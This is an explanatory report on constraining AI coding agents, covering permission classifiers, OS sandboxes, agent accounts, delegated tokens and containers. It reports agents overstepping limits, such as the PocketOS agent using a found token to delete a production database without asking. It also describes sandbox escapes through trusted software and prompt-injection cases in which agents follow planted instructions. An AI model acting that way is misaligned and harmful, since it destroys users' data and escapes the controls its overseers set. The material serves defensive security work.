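| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 142 risky actions in the stress test reported by BestHub | 81% |

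The last test targeted consent, the question the classifier handles worst, by varying how specific the user's request was. Over a third of the agent's actions never reached the classifier because earlier steps had let them through. The miss rate on the rest was 70%. Another language model did the labelling, with some human checking, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the result suggests that auto mode is much better at spotting an obviously dangerous command than at working out the limits of a vague request.

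The classifier also compares best with people on obviously dangerous commands. In the tester study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have added almost nothing. Anthropic also re-graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

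The company's figures on prompt injection are weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed.

Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in March 2026 that he still wanted a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections. He noted that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the software packages a project lists, so they would not stop an attacker who had tampered with one of those packages. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems that customers depend on.

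### Why a check on intent missed the phishing prompt

Auto mode's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the employee had authorised sending out their cloud credentials, because the instruction to do so was in their own message.

A check on intent could have caught this only by determining whether the employee wanted what they had typed, and the text would have been the same either way. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. An approval prompt might not have helped much either, because it would have shown the employee one more step in instructions they had already decided to follow.

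Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule no longer depends on intent, but it still depends on a model recognising that a command sends secrets out, which it may fail to do. A block on reading the credentials file doesn't depend on a model recognising this.

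After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. The team then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A deletion with valid permissions

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

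The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it without asking. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. Railway's API accepted the request, as it would have accepted one from any script, because the token was valid.

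The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. After the deletion, the backups also appeared to be gone. According to early reports, PocketOS had permanently lost months of data, but Railway later recovered all of it.

If the token was needed only for staging, restricting it to that environment would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. If it was also needed for some minor job in production, only restricting it to particular operations would have protected the production volume. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but Techzine notes that such rules are not enforceable controls.

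A second limit, a delay on deletions, would have let PocketOS cancel the agent's request whatever the token was for. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now extended the delay to the API.

Neither remedy protects files on the user's own disk. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds while clearing out a test folder. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) explains that 614 folders inside the test copy were links to the real ones, and the deletion followed the links. The deletion also damaged the project's version history, which was on the same disk. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the story relies on one person's account, in a post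 that has since disappeared.

A rule confining deletions to the test folder would have prevented the loss, as long as it checked where each link led. A copy stored elsewhere would have made the files recoverable. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recovered his syllabus and a year of lecture notes from Dropbox after Claude accidentally deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

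## Process sandboxes on the user's machine

A process sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system applies to a program from the moment it starts. The program still runs under the user's account but with fewer rights than the account has, and every program it starts inherits the limits. In the action set, the permissions (P) stay the same and the boundary (B) narrows.

Subprocesses need to inherit the sandbox's restrictions because the harness can check only the command that the agent requests. If an agent runs a project's tests, the tests may start a package manager, which may then run a stranger's script. NVIDIA points out that the harness can't monitor or control what such a subprocess does, and that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. The kernel handles requests from every process, so it can apply the same rules to the stranger's script as to the original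 command.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

On macOS, agents use a built-in framework called Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile that lists what the command may do. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a simplified version of Codex's profile, which denies everything by default but allows the command to read any file and write in the workspace. When the command tries to open a file or a connection, the kernel checks the request against the profile and returns an error if no rule allows it.

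Linux has several narrower mechanisms, which developers combine.

Bubblewrap changes which files the command can see. It starts with an empty file system, to which the caller adds folders, according to Arch Linux's manual page *bwrap*. Codex adds the whole disk as read-only and then the workspace as writable. Most of the restriction is in place before the command runs, but the kernel still has to block writes to the read-only part. Bubblewrap can also cut the command off from the network. Its maintainers describe it as a tool for building sandboxes, not a finished sandbox, so the protection depends on the policy that the agent's developer writes.

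Seccomp makes the Linux kernel run a filter on each system call a program makes, before carrying the call out. The kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes it as a tool for programs that can do without many of the available calls. A filter can block a whole type of action, such as opening a network connection. It can't block access to secret files while allowing access to harmless ones, because the call contains only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there.

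Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts a process's access by folder. Any process can use it to limit itself without an administrator's help, and can later add restrictions but never remove them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2022). The kernel checks the rules when a process opens a file, not each time it reads or writes afterwards, so files opened before the limits took effect stay usable. Landlock originally covered only files, but the newer kernel documentation also describes rules for network ports.

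In November 2025, Codex restricted file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). It now uses bubblewrap with seccomp, and OpenAI's *Permissions* lists Landlock only as a compatibility fallback.

### One command under the usual policy

The usual policy lets a command read almost anything but write only in the workspace, and it blocks network access. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a project's tests, and one of the project's dependencies contains hostile code.

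| What the command tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the project's code and the system's libraries | Succeeds |
| Write a test report in the workspace | Succeeds |
| Read the user's SSH key in the home folder | Succeeds |
| Send the key to an outside server | Fails, because there is no network |
| Add a line to the shell's start-up file in the home folder | Fails, because the file is outside the workspace |
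| Start a second program that retries both failed actions | The program starts, but both actions fail again |
| Print the key among the test results | Succeeds |
| Delete the project's source code | Succeeds |

The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that without the network limit, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without the file limit, it could tamper with system files to gain network access.

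Printing the key can expose it outside the sandbox, because the harness adds the test results to the conversation that the agent works from. The hostile code has no network access, but the agent may have a web tool that runs outside the sandbox and could send the key out. Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security, a company that protects AI systems, point out in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* that anything a command prints can leak this way.

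### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares the sandbox in Claude Code, as documented in October 2026, with the one in Codex, as documented in mid-2026. The Codex details come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and its companion pages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can commands read? | The whole computer, apart from certain blocked folders | The whole disk, unless the user blocks parts of it |
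| Where can they write? | The working folder, folders the user has added and a temporary folder | The workspace, including temporary folders |
| Can they use the network? | Only through a proxy, with no destinations approved at first | No |
| Which parts of the workspace can't they change? | Claude Code's settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration | The folders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
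| What if the sandbox can't enforce the limits? | If it can't start, commands run without it | On macOS, Codex refuses to run the command |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that the sandbox is on by default in Codex, while Claude Code users have to know it exists and turn it on. An administrator can require the sandbox in either product. OpenAI requires it for its own staff, whose settings allow Codex to run only in its read-only and workspace-writing modes.

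The sandboxes also cover different tools. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so a rule that stops those commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the agent's built-in file reader, which follows separate permission rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits on both Codex's built-in file operations and the programs Codex starts.

Git, the most widely used version-control program, keeps a project's history in the `.git` folder. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, which protects the history, but the agent then needs permission to leave the sandbox before it can save a new version. Claude Code protects only the parts of the folder that can make Git run other programs, so its agent can save versions without leaving the sandbox, but a bad command could also damage earlier versions.

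Because the kernel restricts what the commands can do, the harness can run them without asking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which should ease approval fatigue, but the company doesn't explain how it measured the change. The figure also doesn't measure harm or whether users look more carefully at the remaining prompts. Users can choose a mode that still asks about each sandboxed command, but this gives up most of the benefit.

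### What the sandbox leaves open

Both products allow wide reading because ordinary programs need files from all over the system. A compiler, for example, can't run without opening its libraries. But this leaves most of a user's secrets readable. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to restrict reading themselves. They can name individual files, or turn on a setting that blocks the home folder and other places that hold user files but keeps the working folders readable. Codex users can set up a profile that denies reads across the disk and then allows the workspace and a minimal set of system folders. Blocking whole areas is safer than listing individual files because it also covers secrets the user has forgotten.

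The agent can also ruin anything in the workspace that the policy lets it change, so the user still needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

A sandboxed command also uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Cohen and Fogel warn that a flaw in a shared kernel can let code break out of a container, and a process sandbox has the same weakness. Seccomp reduces the number of system calls an attacker can try, but the allowed calls still run in the host's kernel.

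Exceptions to the sandbox are probably a more common problem than kernel flaws, because they are part of normal use. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The permission mode determines how that request is handled.

- In manual mode, the user decides.
- In auto mode, the classifier decides.
- With permission checks bypassed, the command runs outside the sandbox without any approval.

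Bypassing the checks also lets sandboxed commands contact any destination, unless the user or an administrator has blocked that destination or locked the list of allowed ones. The sandbox then offers little protection against an agent that tries to get around it. Approving a command in advance has a similar but smaller effect, because the approval also covers running that command outside the sandbox.

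A strict mode removes the option to retry, but some common tools, such as Docker, which runs containers, don't work inside the sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it. Users can exclude these tools from the sandbox, but the tools then run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if an excluded program takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, the agent can edit that file and so control what the program does outside the sandbox.

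### When trusted software acts on the agent's files

The same problem arises even when the sandbox allows no exceptions, if other software on the machine trusts files in the workspace. A code editor, for example, may read a project's settings and run the programs they name. If the agent can write those settings, it can stay within every limit on its own process and still cause a program to run outside the sandbox.

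*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways in which coding agents crossed their boundaries. The researchers found and reproduced the cases over several months in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

| Product | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS profile allowed every action that it didn't specifically forbid | Google lowered the severity |
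| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran a program that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's Git extension acted on settings that the path rules had missed | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook defined in the workspace ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | The harness approved a command by its name, without considering its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
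| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The Docker service, which runs outside the sandbox, accepted the agent's requests | Fixed |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. Four of the seven cases clearly fit this description: the task, the Python program, the Git settings and the hook. The other three involved an incomplete list of forbidden actions, a careless approval rule and a powerful service that the agent could reach. These three need different repairs, since protecting settings files would do nothing about the Docker service.

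Google told the researchers that the Antigravity flaws were hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That makes an attack less likely, but programmers often download unfamiliar projects. Pillar sells a product that monitors files passing from agents to other software, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. The fixes from other vendors are better evidence that the flaws were real.

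Claude Code partly addresses this problem by protecting certain files, including its own hooks and the settings folders of two families of code editor. No approval rule can lift this protection. Codex's documented list of protected files is shorter and doesn't include editor settings. Any such list can also miss a file that another program trusts. Cohen and colleagues found this weakness in Antigravity's list of forbidden actions.

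Even a complete list of settings files would not cover the project's own code. OpenAI warns that an agent may write scripts and build steps inside the sandbox that people or tools later run outside it. A coding agent has to write code, so someone has to review that code or run it inside a sandbox too.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection: blocking network access except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. Codex's defaults largely match the first two, and so do Claude Code's once the user turns the sandbox on. Both meet the third only for the configuration files on their lists of protected files.

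NVIDIA also recommends six further controls.

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the entire code editor and everything it starts, if possible under a separate user account.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel by running it in a virtual machine.
- Ask the user about every exception each time it comes up.
- Supply secrets only when a task needs them, without sharing them with the agent.
- Clear out the sandbox regularly, so that code and secrets don't build up in it.

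The fourth is hard to reconcile with the aim of reducing prompts. When a Claude Code user approves a new network destination, the approval lasts for the rest of the session, which NVIDIA would consider too loose. Asking every time would give users more prompts to click through. The advice works best if exceptions are rare, and NVIDIA's own scheme is designed to keep them rare. An organisation first blocks access to critical files, and no user can override the block. The agent can then work freely in the workspace, except on configuration files, and use a short list of approved operations elsewhere. The user is asked only about actions that these rules don't cover.

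Sandboxing the whole editor is the most direct fix for the four cases in which trusted software ran the agent's files, because the editor and its extensions would then have the same limits as the agent. Claude Code users can get a similar result by running the entire program, including its hooks and local MCP servers, inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. The Docker service would still be outside the sandbox, so Cohen and colleagues recommend blocking access to such services unless the task needs them.

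## Agents with an account of their own

A process sandbox removes rights from a program that still runs as the user. An operator can instead give the agent its own account. In the action set, this replaces the user's permissions (P) with those of the new account, which may be narrower or wider.

People use the phrase "an agent's account" for three different things.

- A local account exists on one computer. The operating system uses it to decide which files a process may open.
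- A service account or agent identity exists in an organisation's directory, the central record of its users and their rights. The organisation's databases and internal services recognise it.
- An ordinary online account is a login that someone opens for the agent on a service such as email or code hosting. The service may have no way to tell it from a person's account.

Having one of these doesn't separate the agent from the user in the other two. An agent with its own Windows account can still delete all of Alice's email if its browser is logged in as her.

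### Why Codex needed separate users on Windows

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI came to give its coding agent separate local accounts. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restriction. His team rejected three isolation tools that Windows already had.

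- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. Codex runs whatever shells, package managers and build tools the task calls for.
- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's real tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include Windows Sandbox.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write in the workspace, OpenAI would have had to mark the workspace as less trusted, which would have opened it to every other less trusted program on the machine.

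The team's first design kept the user's identity, didn't ask for administrator rights, and handled file writes well. Windows identifies every user and group by a security identifier (SID), and a developer can create a SID that belongs to no real user. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write in the workspace, except in a few protected folders. Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights, and with this type, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one SID on a short list in the token have permission. If a command tries to change Alice's tax return, the write fails because Alice has permission but no SID on the list does.

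The design had no equally strong way to block the network, because setting Windows Firewall rules generally requires an administrator. Instead, Codex changed the settings that programs usually use to reach the network, so that those programs tried to connect through an address where nothing answered. It also put dummy versions of some connection tools where the shell would find them before the real ones. This limit, which Wiesen calls "advisory", stopped many ordinary programs, but any program that ignored the settings could still connect, whether it was harmless software with its own networking code or hostile code bypassing the limit on purpose.

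Enforcing the block required a firewall that could identify Codex's commands. None of the available ways to identify them worked while they ran under the user's account.

| What a firewall rule could match | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| The user | The commands ran as Alice, so the rule would have covered her own programs too |
| The program | A rule for Codex itself would have missed the programs it starts, and a rule for Python would have blocked every use of Python |
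| The port or address | OpenAI wanted to block all outgoing traffic from certain processes, not one kind of traffic from the whole machine |
| The `sandbox-write` SID | Windows can't match a firewall rule to the extra SIDs in a restricted token |

The commands therefore needed a separate principal, an identity to which Windows could apply separate rules. In the current design, Codex's setup program asks for administrator approval and creates two local users. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. Codex controls a command's network access by choosing which user runs it. The commands still have write-restricted tokens, so the first design's limits on writing still apply.

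In the first design, commands ran as Alice and could read whatever she could. By default, Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile folder, so the new sandbox users could not have opened a project stored in hers. The setup program therefore grants both of them read access to her profile and to common system and program folders, working in the background on a best-effort basis. If a command still can't read a folder, Alice can grant read access to it for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Windows*, a page of the Codex documentation.

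By granting this access, OpenAI gave up a protection that a separate account normally provides. The sandbox users can read most of what Alice can, which may include secrets stored in her profile. The offline user can't send those secrets anywhere directly, but the online user has an open network connection, so code that runs as that user could send out any secret it can read.

Codex itself runs in the user's account. It could not reliably start a restricted process as another user on Windows, so OpenAI added a helper program. Codex starts the helper as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and runs the command. The setup program encrypts the sandbox users' passwords and stores them where those users can't read them. Otherwise, a command running offline might be able to log in as the online user.

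If Codex can't finish the stronger setup, it falls back to OpenAI's first design, whose network limits are only advisory. This can happen when the user declines the administrator prompt, or when company policy forbids new local users, firewall changes or the type of login the sandbox users need. A company that locks down its laptops for security may therefore end up with the weaker sandbox. OpenAI recommends asking the IT department to allow the full setup.

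Existing permissions on the machine can also weaken the sandbox. The list of SIDs in the token includes Everyone, a built-in Windows group. If a folder lets Everyone write to it, a sandboxed command passes both checks and can write there. Codex warns about such folders, but someone has to correct the permissions.

### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced agent accounts for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. The agent gets a standard account, which has no administrator rights. It works in the agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in the original session. The programs the agent operates also run under its account, so Windows can distinguish their activity from the user's.

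Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes how the preview worked in December 2025. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and this turned it on for everyone who used the computer. Agents could then request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could always allow access, always refuse it or have Windows ask every time.

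| | Codex's sandbox users | Windows agent account, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What runs under the account? | Commands, but not Codex itself | The agent's actions and the programs it operates |
| What can it read in the user's profile? | Nearly everything the user can | Six folders, if the user agrees |
| Where can it write in the user's profile? | The workspace | The same six folders |
| What was the main reason for it? | To give the firewall an identity to block | To keep the agent's access and activity apart from the user's |

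The Windows account keeps an agent away from settings and stored logins elsewhere in the profile, which Codex's users may be able to read. But the six folders hold much of what an ordinary person would hate to lose. The documented choices apply to all six together, so a user who wants help sorting photographs has to give the agent access to Documents as well. Agent accounts can also use any folder open to all authenticated users and, by default, any program installed for everyone on the computer.

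Adding another user to the machine caused some early faults. Windows sometimes warned people who were shutting down that someone else was still using the PC, when the other user was the agent. On some company computers, the profiles of agent accounts remained after the agent had finished.

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) listed the workspace as a private preview. Microsoft has since built the same combination of account and session into Microsoft Execution Containers, a system in which developers declare what an agent may use and the operating system enforces those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June. The preview at first supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. The containers became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

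Developers can choose between a session container and a lighter process container. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* explains that a session container has its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the products that already support Execution Containers, and says Anthropic's products will follow. A product that supports Execution Containers may not use a separate account, because the process container doesn't require one. In June, for example, Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot's command-line tool uses process isolation.

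Controls for whole organisations are less advanced. In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft promised that Entra, its directory service for organisations, would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Burgerhout (2026) notes in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that a tool for finding agents on company devices was still in preview in November. The tool can cut a device off from company data if it finds an unapproved agent there.

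### Service accounts, tokens and delegation

A local account on one machine does not give an agent access to a database on another. To use an organisation's systems, an agent needs an identity that those systems recognise. Organisations have long created service accounts for programs that run when nobody is logged in, such as a nightly backup. An agent that watches a shared mailbox overnight is in a similar position because it has no user's login to use.

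An administrator can list the rights a backup program needs because they are the same every night. An agent's needs change with each request, so the easy solution is to grant its account enough rights for anything it might be asked to do. Someone also has to review those rights and close the account when the agent is no longer in use. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management system, since May. It said this raises several questions, including who owns each agent.

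A service account proves its identity with a secret. If that secret is a permanent key, a thief can use it until someone revokes it. Many systems therefore issue short-lived tokens, which expire after a set time, often an hour or less, unless the program renews them. Expiry helps against a stolen or forgotten token, but it does little to stop an agent from misusing a valid one, because an agent can do damage in seconds. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

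*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how an agent that many people share can become a confused deputy. For example, a company gives an assistant access to its source code and internal services. An employee who can't open a project asks the assistant for the project's contents, and the assistant retrieves them using its own access. An attacker who takes over that employee's account can do the same.

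Delegation is meant to prevent this. Under a typical scheme, the agent acts with a token that ties each request to a particular user.

1. Alice logs in and asks the agent for a report.
2. The agent's software presents proof of her login and of its own identity to the organisation's identity service.
3. The identity service issues a short-lived token for the agent to use on Alice's behalf.
4. The database checks the token and returns only what it permits.

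Goel calls these on-behalf-of tokens and requires that they never exceed the user's authority. A stricter version also sets a ceiling for the agent, so that it has only the rights that it and the user share:

P = P(user) ∩ P(agent)

Suppose Alice may read sales and payroll records, Bob may read only sales records, and the agent's account may read sales records and source code.

| Whose rights apply? | What the agent can read for Alice | What the agent can read for Bob |
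|---|---|---|
| The user's | Sales and payroll | Sales |
| The agent's | Sales and source code | Sales and source code |
| Only those they share | Sales | Sales |

If the agent uses only the user's rights, it can read payroll records whenever it works for Alice, even if the task concerns sales. If it uses only its own rights, it can show Bob source code he isn't allowed to see. Limiting the agent to rights that both it and the user hold avoids both problems, but then it can't help Alice with payroll until an administrator expands its own rights. Goel notes that scoped and delegated tokens need extra infrastructure and can complicate work if their limits are too narrow.

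### How a build pipeline enlarges an agent's authority

Goel's paper identifies six categories of risk for agents hosted in the cloud. It assumes that the agent is well-meaning but fallible and that the surrounding systems work as designed.

- Capability–intent mismatch: the agent has more powerful tools than its purpose requires, such as a shell for a job that only involves reading files.
- Ambient authority leakage: the agent's tools automatically use credentials from its environment, even while it works on untrusted material.
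- Indirect secret exposure: a secret gets out through a side route, such as an error log.
- State persistence: a change to a file, database or configuration affects other work after the agent has stopped.
- Prompt injection: planted instructions can do more harm because the agent has tools to carry them out.
- Composition: each step is harmless, but the sequence is not.

A build pipeline is an automated system that tests a program after each change and often releases it. It usually has its own service account, which may hold the credentials for a company's live systems. Even an agent in a tight sandbox, using an account with few permissions, can cause actions that its account doesn't allow if it can start the pipeline. If it can also write the scripts that the pipeline runs, it can choose many of those actions.

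In one of Goel's examples, an agent reviews a proposed code change that contains malicious instructions in its comments. The agent follows them and triggers a workflow that releases software to the live system without approval. The coding agents that Cohen and colleagues studied crossed their boundaries in a similar way, by writing files that trusted programs later used. Reducing the permissions of the agent's account doesn't solve this, because the workflow runs under another account. The workflow has to check who started it and what they are allowed to release.

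Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had tools for files, shell commands, web requests and a pipeline. Goel tested it in four scenarios, ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need or by exposing a secret.

| Risk | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
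|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell when file tools would do | A restricted list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Following instructions planted in project files | A content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that sends secrets out | A policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The content filter did worst because the planted instructions looked much like legitimate project text. It also added about 54 minutes of running time, which Goel attributes to retries. The other safeguards had few drawbacks, although the restricted tool list reduced completed tasks from seven to six.

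Ten runs are too few for precise estimates, and even with no unsafe runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 31%. The third result is close to guaranteed, since an agent can't read secrets that are no longer there. The agent still finished its task in all ten of those runs, so it didn't need the secrets. An agent that has to update a customer database does need some credentials, and Goel leaves such cases to future work. The experiment supports removing authority that a task doesn't use, but it doesn't compare separate accounts with inherited ones.

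### An online account for the agent

On services outside the organisation, the simplest way to give an agent a separate identity is to open an ordinary account for it. Alice can open a mailbox for her agent and forward only the invoices it should process. If the agent follows a malicious instruction in one of them, it can reach only the forwarded mail, and its replies come from its own address instead of hers. If the agent misbehaves, she can close its mailbox and keep her own.

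How well this works depends on what the service lets people share. Many calendars can be shared as read-only, but an online shop may not let a second account return Alice's purchases. For such jobs the agent has to use her login, which gives it all her permissions. A separate account also doesn't identify its holder as an agent, and some website operators object to agents that don't identify themselves.

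### Own identity or the user's?

One reason to give agents their own identity is that logs then no longer attribute their actions to the user. Microsoft makes this a goal for agents on Windows, along with logs that reveal tampering. But the account name shows only which agent acted. Without delegation or a separate record of requests, an investigator still can't tell who asked for a deletion or whether a planted instruction caused it.

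Attackers can exploit agents that run under a user's identity. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*, citing Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026*, describes an attack from August 2025 in which malware in tampered software packages looked for coding agents such as Claude Code on developers' machines, started them with permissive settings and used them to search for secrets. The attack exposed about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files belonging to 225 victims. Separate accounts for the agents would have made their searches easier to pick out in a log, but would probably not have prevented the theft, because malware running as the developer can read the developer's files without an agent.

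A more dependable benefit is that an administrator can disable a misbehaving agent without locking out its user, and so has less reason to hesitate.

A separate account can have narrower rights than the user's, but only if someone sets it up that way. Codex's sandbox users can read nearly as much as the user can because OpenAI granted them that access, and Goel's company assistant can read more than many of the people it serves.

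If an agent inherits its user's rights, administrators don't have to maintain a second set of permissions. If Alice moves from finance to sales, her administrator updates her access and the agent's access changes with it. An agent with its own account might keep its access to finance records until someone remembered to revoke it. With thousands of agents, these outdated permissions could easily outnumber the mistakes that separate accounts prevent.

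An agent that inherits its user's rights also inherits their limits, so Bob can't use it to read something he couldn't open himself. Even Microsoft, which favours separate accounts, says an agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it. But the user's permissions are only an upper limit, and they can be far too broad for the agent, as they were in the PocketOS case.

Whether an agent should have its own account depends largely on how many people it serves and whether they are present. A personal agent doing a short task can use a subset of its user's rights. An agent that runs on a schedule for a whole team has no single user whose rights it can inherit, so it needs its own account. An agent that answers requests from many employees needs its own identity in the logs and a check on what each employee may see.

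Anthropic suggests that the answer "may be a blend of the two". Claude Cowork already moves partway toward this by using separate session tokens with reduced rights. Codex applies a similar idea to files by allowing a write only if both the account that runs the command and an identity created for the sandbox have permission.

Combining the user's identity with the agent's works only if every system that handles a request can recognise both. It fails if a build pipeline runs everything under its own account, or if an online service accepts only one login. Anthropic calls for industry-wide identity standards and points to a project on agent identity and authorisation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until such standards are widely used, an organisation can combine the two identities on systems it controls, but on outside services it often has to choose between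 the user's login and a separate account for the agent.

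## Agents in containers

An agent in a container sees its own file system, its own list of running programs and its own network connection instead of the host machine's. Programmers already use containers to make software run the same way on different machines, so a container is often a convenient way to keep an agent away from a user's files. But the agent's commands still run on the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let them escape the container.

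### How a container is built

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel applies special rules. To start one, Docker sets up several kernel features for the new processes.

Namespaces control what the processes in a container can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace makes a system-wide resource look like a private copy to the processes inside it. Linux has eight types. One gives the container its own set of folders, so the agent sees only the folders made available there. Another gives the container a separate process list, which hides the user's browser and editor from the agent. The rest cover network devices, user IDs, the machine's name, clocks, communication channels between processes, and control groups.

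Control groups limit the processes' use of resources such as memory, processor time and disk access. This stops a runaway program, such as a test that never finishes, from using up the whole machine. According to Docker's security documentation, control groups don't stop one container from reading another's data.

Linux capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate rights. A web server might need the right to use a certain network port but not the right to load code into the kernel. By default, Docker keeps only a short list of capabilities, so a process can be root inside a container and still lack most of root's powers.

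Seccomp, which process sandboxes also use, restricts which system calls a container's processes can make. A program can add restrictions to its filter later but can never remove them, according to teaching notes from Rutgers University.

The host's kernel enforces all of these rules and also handles requests from the container's processes. When an agent in a container opens a file, the request goes to the same kernel that serves the user's own programs. A virtual machine has a separate guest kernel.

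### What a container removes and what restores it

Suppose Alice moves her coding agent from her own user account into a Docker container. She shares her project folder with the container but doesn't pass in any keys.

| Action | In Alice's account | In the container | What would change the container's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her tax return | Yes | No | Sharing her home folder |
| Use her stored cloud login | Yes | No | Passing in a key, or sharing the folder that holds it |
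| Stop her other programs | Yes | No | Sharing the host's process list |
| Use up the machine's memory | Yes | No, if she sets a limit | Leaving out the limit |
| Load code into the host's kernel | No, without administrator rights | No | Granting extra capabilities |
| Delete the project | Yes | Yes | Sharing the folder as read-only |
| Send the project to an outside server | Yes | Yes | Cutting off or filtering the network |

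The container removes most of the ambient authority that came with Alice's account. It doesn't protect the project, because the agent needs access to it. By default, Docker also gives containers a network connection, which does little to stop an agent from sending out whatever it can read.

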